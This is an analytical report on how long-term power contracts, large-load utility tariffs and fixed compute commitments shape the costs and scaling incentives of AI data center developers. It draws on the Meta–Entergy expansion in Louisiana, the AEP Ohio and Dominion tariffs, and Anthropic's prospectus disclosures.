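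Entergy says Meta will pay its full cost of service and that the expansion will save other customers about $2 billion over 20 years. According to Arbaje, that figure is the difference between $30.4 billion in revenue and $28.5 billion in costs, and it assumes Meta renews. If Meta leaves after 20 years, the benefit falls to $991 million, or about 3.5 percent of costs. He points out that the estimated cost of the first project rose by nearly 12 percent in May 2026. A similar increase wouldn't necessarily erase the benefit, because Meta's minimum charges may rise with construction costs. Still, the margin is small for a forecast that depends on 20 years of fuel prices and data center demand.

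Entergy's suggestion that leftover plants would be a gift is also weaker for ten plants than for three. Three plants' 2.3 GW might all go to replacing old generators, but finding other uses for ten plants' 7.5 GW would be much harder. IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) concludes that customers would bear the loss if demand for AI fell short. Its author, Cathy Kunkel, was also an expert witness for the project's opponents, so the report isn't independent support for their case.

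Outsiders can't check the demand forecast because Entergy took it from Meta and keeps parts of it confidential. An administrative law judge ruled in August 2026 that Meta must answer questions about jobs and power use, but the commission overturned the ruling 3 to 1 (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). In November, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* that one of the plants already under construction was over its original budget. The commission was due to vote on the other seven on December 16. Opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

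The plants' capacity is a poor measure of the computing Meta has planned. Meta says its campus could grow to 5 GW, which is two-thirds of the ten plants' capacity. A utility needs spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance, and Entergy says the buildout will also serve the wider grid.

### Gas plants on the site

A data center can avoid some of these disputes by using an on-site gas plant. Other electricity customers then pay none of the plant's cost, though the site may still rely on the grid for backup. The plant's owner takes the risk that the data center will leave and usually protects itself with a long contract or a high rental price. Capacity notes that utilities also work with hyperscalers on such plants, so on-site power does not always bypass the utility.

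The developer Crusoe planned a gas plant of about 360 MW at OpenAI's first Stargate campus, a site of roughly 1.2 GW in Abilene, Texas. The grid was to supply most of the electricity, with the gas plant as backup. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, by contrast, the planned microgrid is the main source, so the delay to its air permit could hold up the whole site.

The AI developer xAI installed gas turbines at its first Memphis data center because it wanted power sooner than the local grid could deliver. It first described them as temporary, until new substations were ready. But in July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 longer-term turbines with a capacity of 247 MW. Solaris Energy Infrastructure rented turbines to xAI and later formed a joint venture with it to own more, in which Solaris holds just over half. Temporary gas power can therefore become permanent, especially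 if the company keeps adding computers faster than the utility adds supply.

Air permits list a plant's capacity and emissions but not who pays for the gas. Companies that rent out turbines rarely take on fuel-price risk, so the data center's side probably pays for the gas in both Abilene and Memphis. Anthropic has explicitly agreed to have fuel costs passed on to it at its planned on-site plants.

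Renting a turbine puts less long-term pressure on a developer than having a plant built under a 20-year contract, because the turbine's owner can move it to another customer. The developer pays for that flexibility in rent and often in extra fuel, since small turbines tend to be less efficient than large plants.

### How a large-load tariff works

Meta negotiated its terms with Entergy privately. Some states instead publish standard terms for very large customers, called large-load tariffs. In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission approved one for new data centers of 25 MW or more. It also told the utility AEP Ohio to lift its moratorium on connecting new data centers in central Ohio, which AEP Ohio had imposed because its transmission lines could not supply them all.

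Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a developer must first control the land and pay up to $100,000 for a study of how to connect the site. If the connection is feasible, the developer then has 60 days to sign the service contract and a separate agreement on construction costs. That agreement requires the developer to reimburse AEP Ohio for all construction costs if, before the utility has connected the site, the developer cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months.

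The service contract allows a load ramp period of up to four years for the site to reach full size, and then runs for another eight. The customer must contract for at least 50 percent of its final capacity in the first year, 65 percent in the second, 80 percent in the third and 90 percent in the fourth. For large sites, the minimum bill is based on 85 percent of contracted capacity, even if the site uses far less. Under AEP Ohio's earlier tariff, the minimum bill was based on 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys.

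AEP Ohio also requires collateral equal to half the minimum charges over the whole contract. A customer is exempt if it has strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. That exemption favors the largest technology companies, while a smaller developer may have to tie up a lot of money before its site opens.

A customer can leave early only after five years of service beyond the ramp period, when three years of the original contract remain. Until then, it owes the minimum charges whether or not it uses any power. The exit fee equals 36 months of minimum charges, so a customer that leaves pays about what it would have owed by staying to the end. It can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to 25 percent of its capacity to another data center, but it can't profit from the transfer.

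### A bill for 500 MW when the site uses 200 MW

Suppose a data center contracts for 500 MW, takes the slowest ramp allowed, and never draws more than 200 MW. AEP Ohio would bill it for at least these amounts:

| Contract year | Contracted capacity | Minimum billed demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 MW | 212.5 MW |
| 2 | 325 MW | 276.3 MW |
| 3 | 400 MW | 340 MW |
| 4 | 450 MW | 382.5 MW |
| 5 to 12 | 500 MW | 425 MW |

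Using an illustrative charge of $8 per kilowatt per month, the monthly bill from the fifth year would be

425,000 kW × $8 = $3.4 million.

A bill based on actual use would be

200,000 kW × $8 = $1.6 million.

The data center therefore pays more than twice as much for its grid connection as it would without the minimum. Over the 12 years, its minimum charges come to about $443 million, so the collateral would be about $221 million. The exit fee would be about $122 million.

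These charges are mostly for the grid. In Ohio, a data center buys its energy separately and can spend less on it by using less. At an illustrative energy price of $50 per MWh, running the site at 500 MW all year would cost $219 million for energy and $48 million for grid charges. The minimum grid bill of about $41 million is 15 percent of that total. An Ohio data center that shut down could therefore avoid most of its electricity costs, unless it had also signed a take-or-pay contract for energy. In Louisiana, Meta's minimum charges would also cover power plants, so a larger part of its bill is fixed.

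Virginia's regulator approved a newer tariff for Dominion Energy in November 2025, to take effect in January 2027. It requires large customers to sign 14-year contracts and pay grid charges on at least 85 percent of their contracted demand and generation charges on at least 60 percent. The same half-used site would pay for 425 MW of grid capacity, as in Ohio, and also for 300 MW of generation.

AEP Ohio's queue of data center requests fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW once developers faced the new tariff's terms. The drop may overstate how much computing developers abandoned, because before the tariff they could hold a place in the queue cheaply and request power for the same project from several utilities. Some of the missing projects may have gone to other states, and others may never have had a customer.

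### The dispute over minimum bills

Consumer advocates support minimum bills because the utility must build for the demand a data center requests, even if that demand never materializes. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio accepted that argument, saying the tariff would protect other customers from paying for underused investments (PUCO, 2025). The state's consumer advocate and Walmart supported the tariff.

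Synapse Energy Economics' *In the Dark* recommends standard contract lengths, minimum charges, exit fees and collateral for data centers in Mississippi, where Entergy also signs individual contracts with them. Standard terms also make it easier for outsiders to see what a company has promised, which is hard when the contract is confidential, as in Louisiana.

In Ohio, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, a Meta subsidiary and an industry group called the Data Center Coalition proposed their own settlement. The regulator rejected it, according to the research institute EPRI. Some manufacturers took the data centers' side. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that AEP and the regulator provided no analysis showing that the minimums were necessary. The association's expert witness had testified that the tariff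 could create several billion dollars in new costs for customers.

The association also quotes AEP telling investors that contractual minimums were helping to increase its revenue. That gives AEP an interest in high minimums, but it doesn't show that other customers lose from them. Power Magazine reports that AEP Ohio must record exit fees and seized collateral as a liability, so that it doesn't collect the same transmission costs twice. A stronger objection is that high minimum bills reduce a data center's reward for using less power than planned, whether by becoming more efficient or by agreeing to cut its use when the grid is short.

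Minimum bills can also favor the largest companies. A hyperscaler with several sites and plenty of cash can pay for an underused connection for years, while a smaller company may have to use the capacity quickly or give up the project. The same tariff could therefore discourage speculative growth and put more pressure on the smaller developers that do sign.

### Pledges to cover price increases

Some AI companies have promised to protect other electricity customers without waiting for regulators. Besides paying for grid upgrades, Anthropic says it will work to bring enough new generation online to match its data centers' needs. Until that generation is online, it says it will cover the price increases its demand causes.

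The promise about upgrades is fairly easy to make enforceable, because a utility can write the amount into a service contract and bill for it. The promise about prices is harder, because someone must estimate what electricity would have cost without the data center. If a data center raised prices by $1 per MWh in a region that uses 100 million MWh a year, other customers would pay nearly $100 million more each year. Anthropic says it will work with utilities and outside experts on such estimates, but it has not published a formula or given anyone the power to settle disagreements.

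The pledge is also weaker for much of the compute Anthropic uses. It applies directly to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own work. Where it leases capacity in existing data centers, Anthropic says only that it is "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices.

Meta has made similar commitments under the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and Entergy presents the Louisiana expansion as consistent with it. Whether Meta covers the "full cost" depends on whether that term includes the fuel and leftover plant costs that critics have raised. Meta could pay everything it owes for 20 years and still leave other customers to pay some of those costs. Its promise of $140 million for energy efficiency programs is narrower but much easier to check.

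Earthjustice reported that a consumer group said state regulators would ultimately have to enforce the White House pledge. A regulator can enforce the pledge by making it a condition of approval or putting it in a tariff. Otherwise, a customer whose bill rises has little to rely on beyond the company's concern for its reputation.

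## How fixed power payments push a developer to add compute

Once a company must pay for power whether or not it uses it, the bill no longer affects many of its later decisions. But the power bill is small compared with the other costs of AI compute, which limits how much this changes a developer's behavior. That weakens the run, refit and grow claims to different degrees.

### When a site keeps running

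Under what economists call the shutdown rule, a business keeps running as long as its revenue exceeds the costs it would avoid by closing. Electricity is normally avoidable, since a data center that switches off its computers draws very little. Under a take-or-pay contract it is not, because the company owes the same amount whether or not it uses the power. If the company can resell the power, though, running the site still means giving up what the market would have paid. If the contract passes fuel costs through to the company, only the gas plant's fixed charges are unavoidable, because an idle plant burns no fuel.

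The research institute Epoch AI models a typical US site with 1 GW of computing equipment and puts its total cost at $8.5 billion a year, including a yearly share of the cost of chips and buildings. Epoch AI assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh, that the equipment draws 71 percent of its maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to that draw. On these assumptions, electricity would cost about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the total.

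The analyst firm theCUBE Research calls electricity's small share of the total cost a trap, since most of that total is the price of chips. This is a good objection when a company is deciding whether to shut down, because switching off chips it has already bought won't recover their cost. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a 1 GW site costs $0.9 billion a year to run, and electricity makes up about two-thirds of that.

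Even so, revenue is far larger. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, value compute at $2.40 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip, a market rental price. Their example site has 100,000 chips and a maximum demand of about 131 MW, so each MWh supports computing worth at least

100,000 × $2.40 ÷ 131 ≈ $1,830.

At that rate, a 1 GW site would earn about $16 billion a year. The table combines this figure with Epoch AI's running costs to show how far rents would have to fall before closing the site made sense. The last column assumes the rent on an old chip falls as fast as the performance per dollar of new chips improves, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at 49 percent a year.

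| Power terms | Avoidable cost per year | Closing pays if rents fall below | Age of chips by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only for power used | $0.9 billion | 6% of today's level | 7 years |
| Take-or-pay, resale at $50 per MWh | $0.7 billion | 4% | 8 years |
| Take-or-pay, no resale | $0.3 billion | 2% | 10 years |

These figures are rough, partly because some running costs, such as property tax, would continue after a shutdown. Still, take-or-pay probably makes no difference to a site full of new chips, which would run under any of these terms, but it could keep old chips in use for up to three more years. *The AI Power Surge*, by the think tank CSIS, notes that data centers try to run around the clock at close to full capacity anyway, to earn back their investment.

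The shutdown rule doesn't determine whether a developer uses its computers to serve customers or to train models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that a developer first chooses how much compute to have, and demand then determines how much of it serves customers. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half trains new models. At the same ratio of revenue to compute, a company with only $90 billion in revenue would use $30 billion of compute to serve customers and have $70 billion left for training. It would lose $10 billion that year but train stronger models than it had planned.

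This is the most direct way fixed payments could lead to extra scaling. But it comes from paying for all the compute in advance, and power is a minor part of that payment. The developer could also rent out its spare compute, as Newkirk and colleagues say any operator should when its own work is worth less than the market rent. A developer that stopped training for safety reasons would have the same incentive to rent out its compute, possibly to a rival that was still training.

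### The cost of walking away

Suppose a company has agreed to buy 1 GW around the clock at $80 per MWh and then needs none of it. Its yearly bill is

8.76 million MWh × $80 = $701 million.

Reselling all of it at a market price of $50 brings in $438 million, so the company loses $263 million a year. If 15 years remain on the contract, the total loss is about $3.9 billion before discounting.

The yearly loss is about 3 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of what a gigawatt of AI compute costs. That estimate rises to $13 billion a year if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Power is an even smaller share of the cost in other estimates. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. In the investment research note *Anthropic*, Peterson (2026) puts recent rental deals at about $16 billion per gigawatt, a price that includes the supplier's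 profit.

The loss also depends on why the company is leaving. If one developer paused while power was scarce, it might resell its supply for $80 or more and lose nothing. If demand for AI fell across the industry, many companies would be reselling power at once, and a market price of $30 would raise the yearly loss to $438 million. An agreed pause by all developers could have the same effect, so power contracts might make a joint slowdown more expensive for each company than slowing down alone.

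A developer that rents its compute can face a much larger fixed payment. If it must pay $10 billion to $16 billion a year for a gigawatt of compute regardless of use, it owes 14 to 23 times the power bill in the example. So if a developer can't afford to slow down, the main reason is the cost of chips and buildings, even if the power contract lasts longest.

### Refitting a site during a long contract

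The refit claim starts from the mismatch between 20-year power terms and five-year chip leases such as Anthropic's. Building leases can fall between the two. The initial lease at Lake Mariner, one of the sites being built for Anthropic's use, runs for ten years, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026). *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) compares such mismatches to the fiber-optic networks of the early 2000s, which were eventually useful but were often built with the wrong financing and at the wrong time.

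How much compute a refit adds depends on how quickly chips improve. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in hardware efficiency at roughly 40 percent a year. Two trends in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* imply nearly the same rate. The record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten, so compute per watt grows by

2^(12/7) ÷ 2^(12/10) ≈ 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year.

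Over a five-year chip lease, that compounds to

1.4^5 ≈ 5.4.

If a company refitted a site every five years, the second set of chips would do 5.4 times as much computing as the first on the same power. The third would do 29 times as much as the first, and the fourth, installed in year 15, about 156 times. The trend in chip efficiency may not last that long. If efficiency improved by only 20 percent a year, each refit would multiply compute by about 2.5.

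The fixed power bill is only a minor reason to refit. In Epoch AI's model, servers make up 60 percent of the yearly cost of a 1 GW site, or about $5.1 billion a year on a purchase of more than $20 billion. If the company paid only for the power it used, a refit would have to earn $5.8 billion a year to cover the servers and $701 million of power. Under take-or-pay without resale, it has to cover only the servers, which is 12 percent less. If the company can resell the power at $50 per MWh, the reduction is about 5 percent.

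A better reason to refit a site is that it already has a power connection, so the company avoids most of the wait for a new site. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW data center in the US more than $500 million over its life. The time saved would be worth just as much under a contract with no minimum payment, so companies will probably refit their sites whatever their contracts oblige them to pay.

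### Why a fixed bill does not require new sites

Refits alone can't keep up with the industry's growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Even growth of 2.5 times a year compounds to almost 100 times in five years, compared with 5.4 times from a refit. A developer that chooses to match either trend needs more gigawatts, but one content with 5.4 times the compute could manage with the power it has.

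Owing money on an old site also does not change the return on a new one. *AI for AI* (2026), which models investment in power supply for data centers, finds that investors with a valuable portfolio do not necessarily keep building, because they consider what the next addition would earn, and new supply can reduce the revenue of existing supply. The same reasoning applies to data centers. A company has reason to build a new site that would earn more than its full cost, whether or not it has old debts. If the site would earn less, building it would make those debts harder to pay.

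Fixed payments can therefore cause growth only indirectly, by changing what the company needs from its customers, how it raises money or how its rivals behave.

### Customers, lenders and shareholders

Anthropic says in its S-1 that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate enough cash to meet its commitments. Herrera and Kahn (2026) point out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of its customers can leave at short notice. More customers generally need more compute. Amodei also argued that a developer that served only its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. The need to pay for compute it has already committed to could therefore lead a developer to buy more.

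Fixed power payments don't necessarily push a developer to add compute. New customers can use capacity the developer has already contracted for, and more efficient models can serve more people on the same chips. The payments are also rising because the developer signed for more compute, so it had already chosen some of the growth they seem to force.

Borrowing makes the next expansion easier. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than 1 GW of Google chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose lease payments repay the debt. About $24 billion of the debt has an interest rate of 5.75 percent, and $4.5 billion has a rate of 8.5 percent. Once the company has borrowed the full amount, interest on those two parts alone comes to nearly $1.8 billion a year, about two and a half times the power bill in the example above.

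Power contracts help with this kind of financing because lenders want sites that can open on time. Epoch AI notes that a site with a large power connection and permits is not interchangeable with empty land. Investors lent another $15.2 billion for five such sites, and the backers of the chip financing hope to support more than 20 GW of deployments through 2028. The contracts enable companies to grow, but whether they do still depends on expected demand.

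A supplier that invests in its own customer gains from the customer's growth as both seller and investor, but it also loses in both roles if the customer fails. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that the usual investor pressure to limit spending on compute disappears entirely when a cloud company invests in a developer that is also its customer. Broadcom has backed most of the debt on Anthropic's chips and could owe up to $29 billion, so it has reason to care whether Anthropic can pay.

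Lenders have less to gain from growth, because they receive the same interest however well the borrower does. But when a company is close to failing, its shareholders may favor a risky project even if it loses money on average. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion and has only $8 billion. It could spend $2 billion of that on a new model with a 20 percent chance of earning $8 billion, for an expected return of only $1.6 billion. If the company does nothing, its shareholders get nothing. If it builds the model and succeeds, they keep $4 billion after paying the debt, and if the model fails, the lenders bear the $2 billion loss.

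Economists call this gambling for resurrection. It is the clearest case in which fixed obligations would give owners a reason to fund scaling even if they expected it to lose money. The largest power buyers, such as Google and Microsoft, are far from that position, but a smaller developer with large commitments could come close to it if demand fell sharply.

### Capacity built to deter rivals

A company might also try to discourage competitors by building more capacity than its customers need. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms can deter newcomers by having enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if they leave some of it idle while nobody enters. This works partly because the investment is irreversible, so rivals know the capacity will still be there if they enter.

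The economist Avinash Dixit revised the argument in 1980. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain his model, in which an established firm chooses its capacity, a rival decides whether to enter, and then the two compete. Suppose capacity for one unit of output costs $40 and producing the unit costs another $10. Before building, the firm must expect an extra unit to bring in at least $50. Once the capacity is built, the firm gains from producing any unit that brings in more than $10, so a rival should expect it to defend its sales. The threat to keep producing works only for capacity the firm would use after the rival entered, so a firm in Dixit's model never builds capacity just to leave it idle.

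Take-or-pay contracts can strengthen this commitment. Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* finds that established firms are in a weaker position when they have fixed costs they could avoid by leaving the market. This implies that a firm that must pay for its power even if it leaves is harder to drive out, unless it can easily resell the power. Most of the deterrence still comes from chips and buildings, because they account for most of the cost.

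The theory fits frontier AI only partly. Amodei expects three or four main developers to survive because entering the market is so expensive. But Spence and Dixit describe an established firm facing a newcomer, and the leading AI developers are all expanding at once. One company's new capacity might lead another to build more. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which models the race to release new AI models, notes that a firm falling behind may invest more to catch up, or invest less because the prize has shrunk.

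Little so far suggests that developers are building capacity mainly as a deterrent. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages, which would be an ordinary reason to buy more capacity.

### The value of waiting

Large fixed payments also give a company reason to delay investing. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained why in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). When a company can't undo an investment and may learn more by waiting, the option to decide later has value, and investing now gives up that option.

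Suppose a site costs $10 billion to build and has an equal chance of being worth $16 billion or $6 billion. Its expected value is $11 billion, so building today gains $1 billion on average. If the company can wait a year to learn what the site will be worth, it will build only in the good case and gain $6 billion half the time, an average of $3 billion. It should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable. But if rivals took enough customers during that year to reduce the good outcome to $11 billion, waiting would gain only $0.5 billion on average, and the company should build now.

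Amodei described the same tradeoff on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute and its revenue came to only $800 billion, it would unavoidably go bankrupt. Anthropic therefore buys less compute than it would need if its revenue kept growing tenfold each year, and accepts that it may have to turn customers away. The prospect of fixed payments makes a company more careful before it signs a contract, however the payments affect its behavior afterward.

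Anthropic's strategy of securing sites early and buying chips later lets it put off committing to most of the cost. Peterson estimates that a building with power but no chips costs about $2 million per MW each year, about an eighth of the $16 million for complete compute. A company may therefore sign an early power contract while it is still unsure how fast it wants to grow.

### Sunk costs and the sunk-cost fallacy

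It is rational to keep running a paid-for site if it still earns more than its avoidable cost. A company commits the sunk cost fallacy when it spends more on a poor project because of the money it has already spent. For example, it might buy $20 billion of new chips that it doesn't expect to pay off, to avoid "wasting" a power contract that it could leave at a loss of $4 billion.

Companies do sometimes let costs they can no longer change affect later decisions. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studies mergers in which the buyer paid with a fixed number of its own shares. Stock market movements after the two sides signed changed the final cost of the acquisition more or less at random. An increase in that cost from the 25th to the 75th percentile made buyers 8 to 9 percent less likely to sell the acquired business later, although a rational buyer would have ignored the difference.

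By contrast, *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) found that people playing for real money were less likely to continue the more they had already invested. The same study reproduced the usual sunk cost fallacy when the choices were hypothetical. Guenzel's evidence is closer to the case of AI developers because it concerns large corporate decisions, but those decisions were about keeping a business, not expanding one. It therefore better supports the claim that power contracts push a developer to keep running its existing compute than the claim that they push it to add more.

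### Cause or symptom

Perhaps developers sign power contracts because they have already decided to scale, and the contracts add no pressure of their own. The timing favors this view, since training compute was growing fivefold a year well before technology companies began signing large nuclear contracts in 2024.

Developers' willingness to pay for speed supports the same conclusion. Newkirk and colleagues compared ways of powering a data center, including as a cost the rent its chips could have earned during construction. Off-grid solar power with batteries was rarely the cheapest source of energy, but it was the cheapest option overall in 85 percent of US locations because it was faster to build. In West Texas, that power would cost $270 per MWh. The calculation probably overstates the cost of delay for companies that wait to buy their chips, but a developer willing to pay that much to start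 earlier already has a use for the compute in mind.

Developers would still be rivals if the contracts disappeared. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief among AI developers that progress may need to slow but no company can risk slowing down alone.

*Power Couple* (Gui and Dai, 2026) suggests how both views could be right. In its model, a developer chooses a level of capability, x, between 0 and 1. That capability has a market value of θx^λ and takes kx^(1+α) units of energy to reach, where θ and k set the overall scale, and λ and α determine how quickly value and energy use rise with capability. The developer has a limited amount of dedicated renewable power, for example from a PPA, and buys any additional power at a higher price.

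In an illustrative case, a model of capability x, where the maximum is 1, is worth 3.5x² and uses x units of energy. Each unit costs 2 under the contract and 4 from the grid. Without a contract, the most capable model would earn 3.5 and cost 4, so the developer builds nothing. If a contract covers a quarter of the energy, the cost falls to 3.5 and the project breaks even. The developer then moves from building nothing to building the most capable model. Contracting more power beyond that point saves money but doesn't increase scale.

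Gui and Dai find such a jump when value grows at least as fast as energy use. When value grows more slowly, the developer's chosen scale rises smoothly with contracted power over a middle range and stays flat below and above that range. Dedicated power can therefore cause a developer near a threshold to scale, but make no difference to one well past it. Electricity is only about 7 percent of the cost of compute, so its price alone will seldom put a developer near a threshold. A power shortage could, because a developer can't run chips without power.

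The contracts could also start as a symptom and become a cause later. A developer might sign for 20 years in 2026 because it plans to grow, change its mind in 2031 and still owe the money. Some observations would help to tell the two apart:

| What to observe | If contracts cause scaling | If they only follow plans |
|---|---|---|
| Spending plans before and after signing | Plans grow after the contract | Plans were already in place |
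| Response to a fall in demand for AI | Buyers on strict terms cut compute less than similar buyers on flexible terms | Both cut by similar amounts |
| Sites whose chips need replacing | Companies refit more often where minimum payments have years to run | Minimum payments make no difference |
| An accidental rise in a fixed bill | The company expands more than its peers | The company expands no more than its peers |

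The last test resembles Guenzel's. It would also show whether any effect came from the sunk-cost fallacy, since a rise in a bill it can't avoid should not lead a financially healthy company to expand. Outsiders can't yet make most of these comparisons because companies keep many contract terms confidential and demand for AI compute has not fallen far enough to show how they would respond.

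## What company filings show about the size of the commitments

Whether fixed payments could trap a developer depends on how large they are compared with its income, and most developers publish too little for outsiders to make that comparison. Anthropic is the main exception, because it had to publish a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the prospectus's second amendment lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations. Most of that is for compute and supporting infrastructure, including power.

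### Where future payments appear in the accounts

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. Under US rules, a company that has agreed to buy electricity in 2035 owes nothing for it until the generator delivers it, so the contract normally stays off the balance sheet until then. If the buyer has promised a fixed or minimum amount and can't cancel, the promise usually appears in the notes to the accounts as a purchase commitment.

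The rules for leases are stricter. Under the accounting standard Topic 842, companies record a liability for almost every lease longer than a year. They record it when the owner makes the building or chips available, which can be years after signing. Until then, the agreement is classed as a lease not yet commenced and appears only in the notes to the financial statements. A power contract can also count as a lease if the buyer takes nearly all of one plant's output and controls how the plant runs. A contract for an on-site gas plant might qualify, but a contract for a share of a nuclear plant's output on the public grid usually would not.

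Even after a lease begins, the liability is smaller than the sum of the remaining payments, because accountants discount future payments. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 20 years adds up to $20 billion. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the balance sheet would show about $11.5 billion.

A company that guarantees someone else's bill records the estimated value of that guarantee when it signs. This value can be a small fraction of the most the company might have to pay, and it discloses that maximum in the notes to its financial statements. The risk factors section of a prospectus describes what could go wrong, but often without giving amounts.

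| Obligation | When it reaches the balance sheet | What investors can see earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of power or cloud compute | After delivery, until the buyer pays | Fixed or minimum payments, in the notes |
| Lease of a building or chips | When the tenant can start using it | Signed leases not yet commenced, in the notes |
| Guarantee of another company's bill | At signing, at its estimated value | The maximum payment, in the notes |
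| Fuel pass-through | After the plant burns the fuel, until the buyer pays | Often only a warning in the risk factors |

"Off-balance-sheet" is only partly accurate for some of Anthropic's chip financing, in which a separate company borrows the money and leases the chips to Anthropic. The loans stay off Anthropic's balance sheet as long as accounting rules don't treat Anthropic as controlling the borrower, but Anthropic must record its own liability for the lease once it receives the chips. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described one such deal, worth roughly $36 billion, as reportedly meant to be off the balance sheet. By August, Forkast put Anthropic's "off-balance-sheet chip-lease debt" at $71 billion.

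"Hidden" is also a poor description of the $900.9 billion, since anyone can read the total in the filing. The word was fair until October 2026, because Anthropic was still a private company and outsiders had to piece its commitments together from press reports. It still fits many of the details, especially the price of power and the exit terms of individual contracts.

### How the total grew and when it falls due

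Anthropic signed most of these contracts in 2026. On June 30, 2026, it had promised suppliers $265.6 billion in fixed or minimum payments, up from $54.6 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub. Its leases that had not yet begun rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion over the same six months. Agreements after June 30 added about $245 billion. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, so its own capital spending leaves out nearly all of this expansion.

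Press reports gave different totals because they counted different things. Forlini's figure of up to $567 billion included an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic excludes from its table of commitments. Kahn reported as much as $750 billion, including chip leases. The $895.4 billion figure in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) came from the first amendment to the prospectus, which filled in a total the original had left blank. Eight days later, the second amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion.

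Cloud contracts with three of Anthropic's investors make up almost a third of the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the suppliers deliver it, so payments for a data center that opens a year late should also start late.

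The second amendment divides the $900.9 billion into three periods. The annual averages below follow from its figures.

| Period | Expected payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The largest payments are due in the late 2020s. Anthropic has not yet signed most of the contracts it would need for the 2030s, so the drop in payments after 2030 doesn't show that it plans to shrink. Its chip leases last about five years, so the later payments are probably mostly for long-term power, buildings and cloud services. These payments suggest that a developer's commitments in the 2030s will be much smaller than its present ones unless it keeps signing new contracts.

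### The energy terms

Anthropic's longest commitments are for power and the buildings that use it. Some run for 20 years, and Global Data Center Hub reports that these include "annual escalators", or yearly price rises. If a payment rose by 2 percent a year, for example, the last of 20 annual payments would be 46 percent higher than the first, and the total would be 21 percent higher than at a flat price.

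Some of these arrangements also have take-or-pay terms for compute and pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap. The $900.9 billion probably excludes future fuel costs, since Anthropic can't know what gas will cost in 2040 and has promised no fixed amount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) adds that the planned sites could face pipeline bottlenecks.

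An uncapped cost sounds alarming, but fuel is cheap compared with compute. Suppose on-site plants supply 1 GW all year, burn 8 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each MWh, and pay $4 per million Btu. The yearly fuel bill is

8.76 million MWh × 8 × $4 ≈ $280 million.

If the price of gas doubled, Anthropic would pay another $280 million a year, or 0.4 percent of the $70.7 billion it expects to pay in the first year. A gas price shock at a site of this size would therefore hardly affect its ability to keep operating.

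Anthropic's guarantee of a colocation provider's power contract is capped at $500 million, which is also small compared with the total. At $80 per MWh, $500 million would buy 1 GW of continuous power for about eight and a half months. Anthropic would lose less if it could use or resell the electricity.

Anthropic also appears to be buying power equipment directly. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas equipment supplier. Anthropic took over orders that OnePWR had placed with Caterpillar, along with the ability to design and install the plants. The generators should become available within two years. Hong describes the deal as the largest direct investment in power equipment by an AI company.

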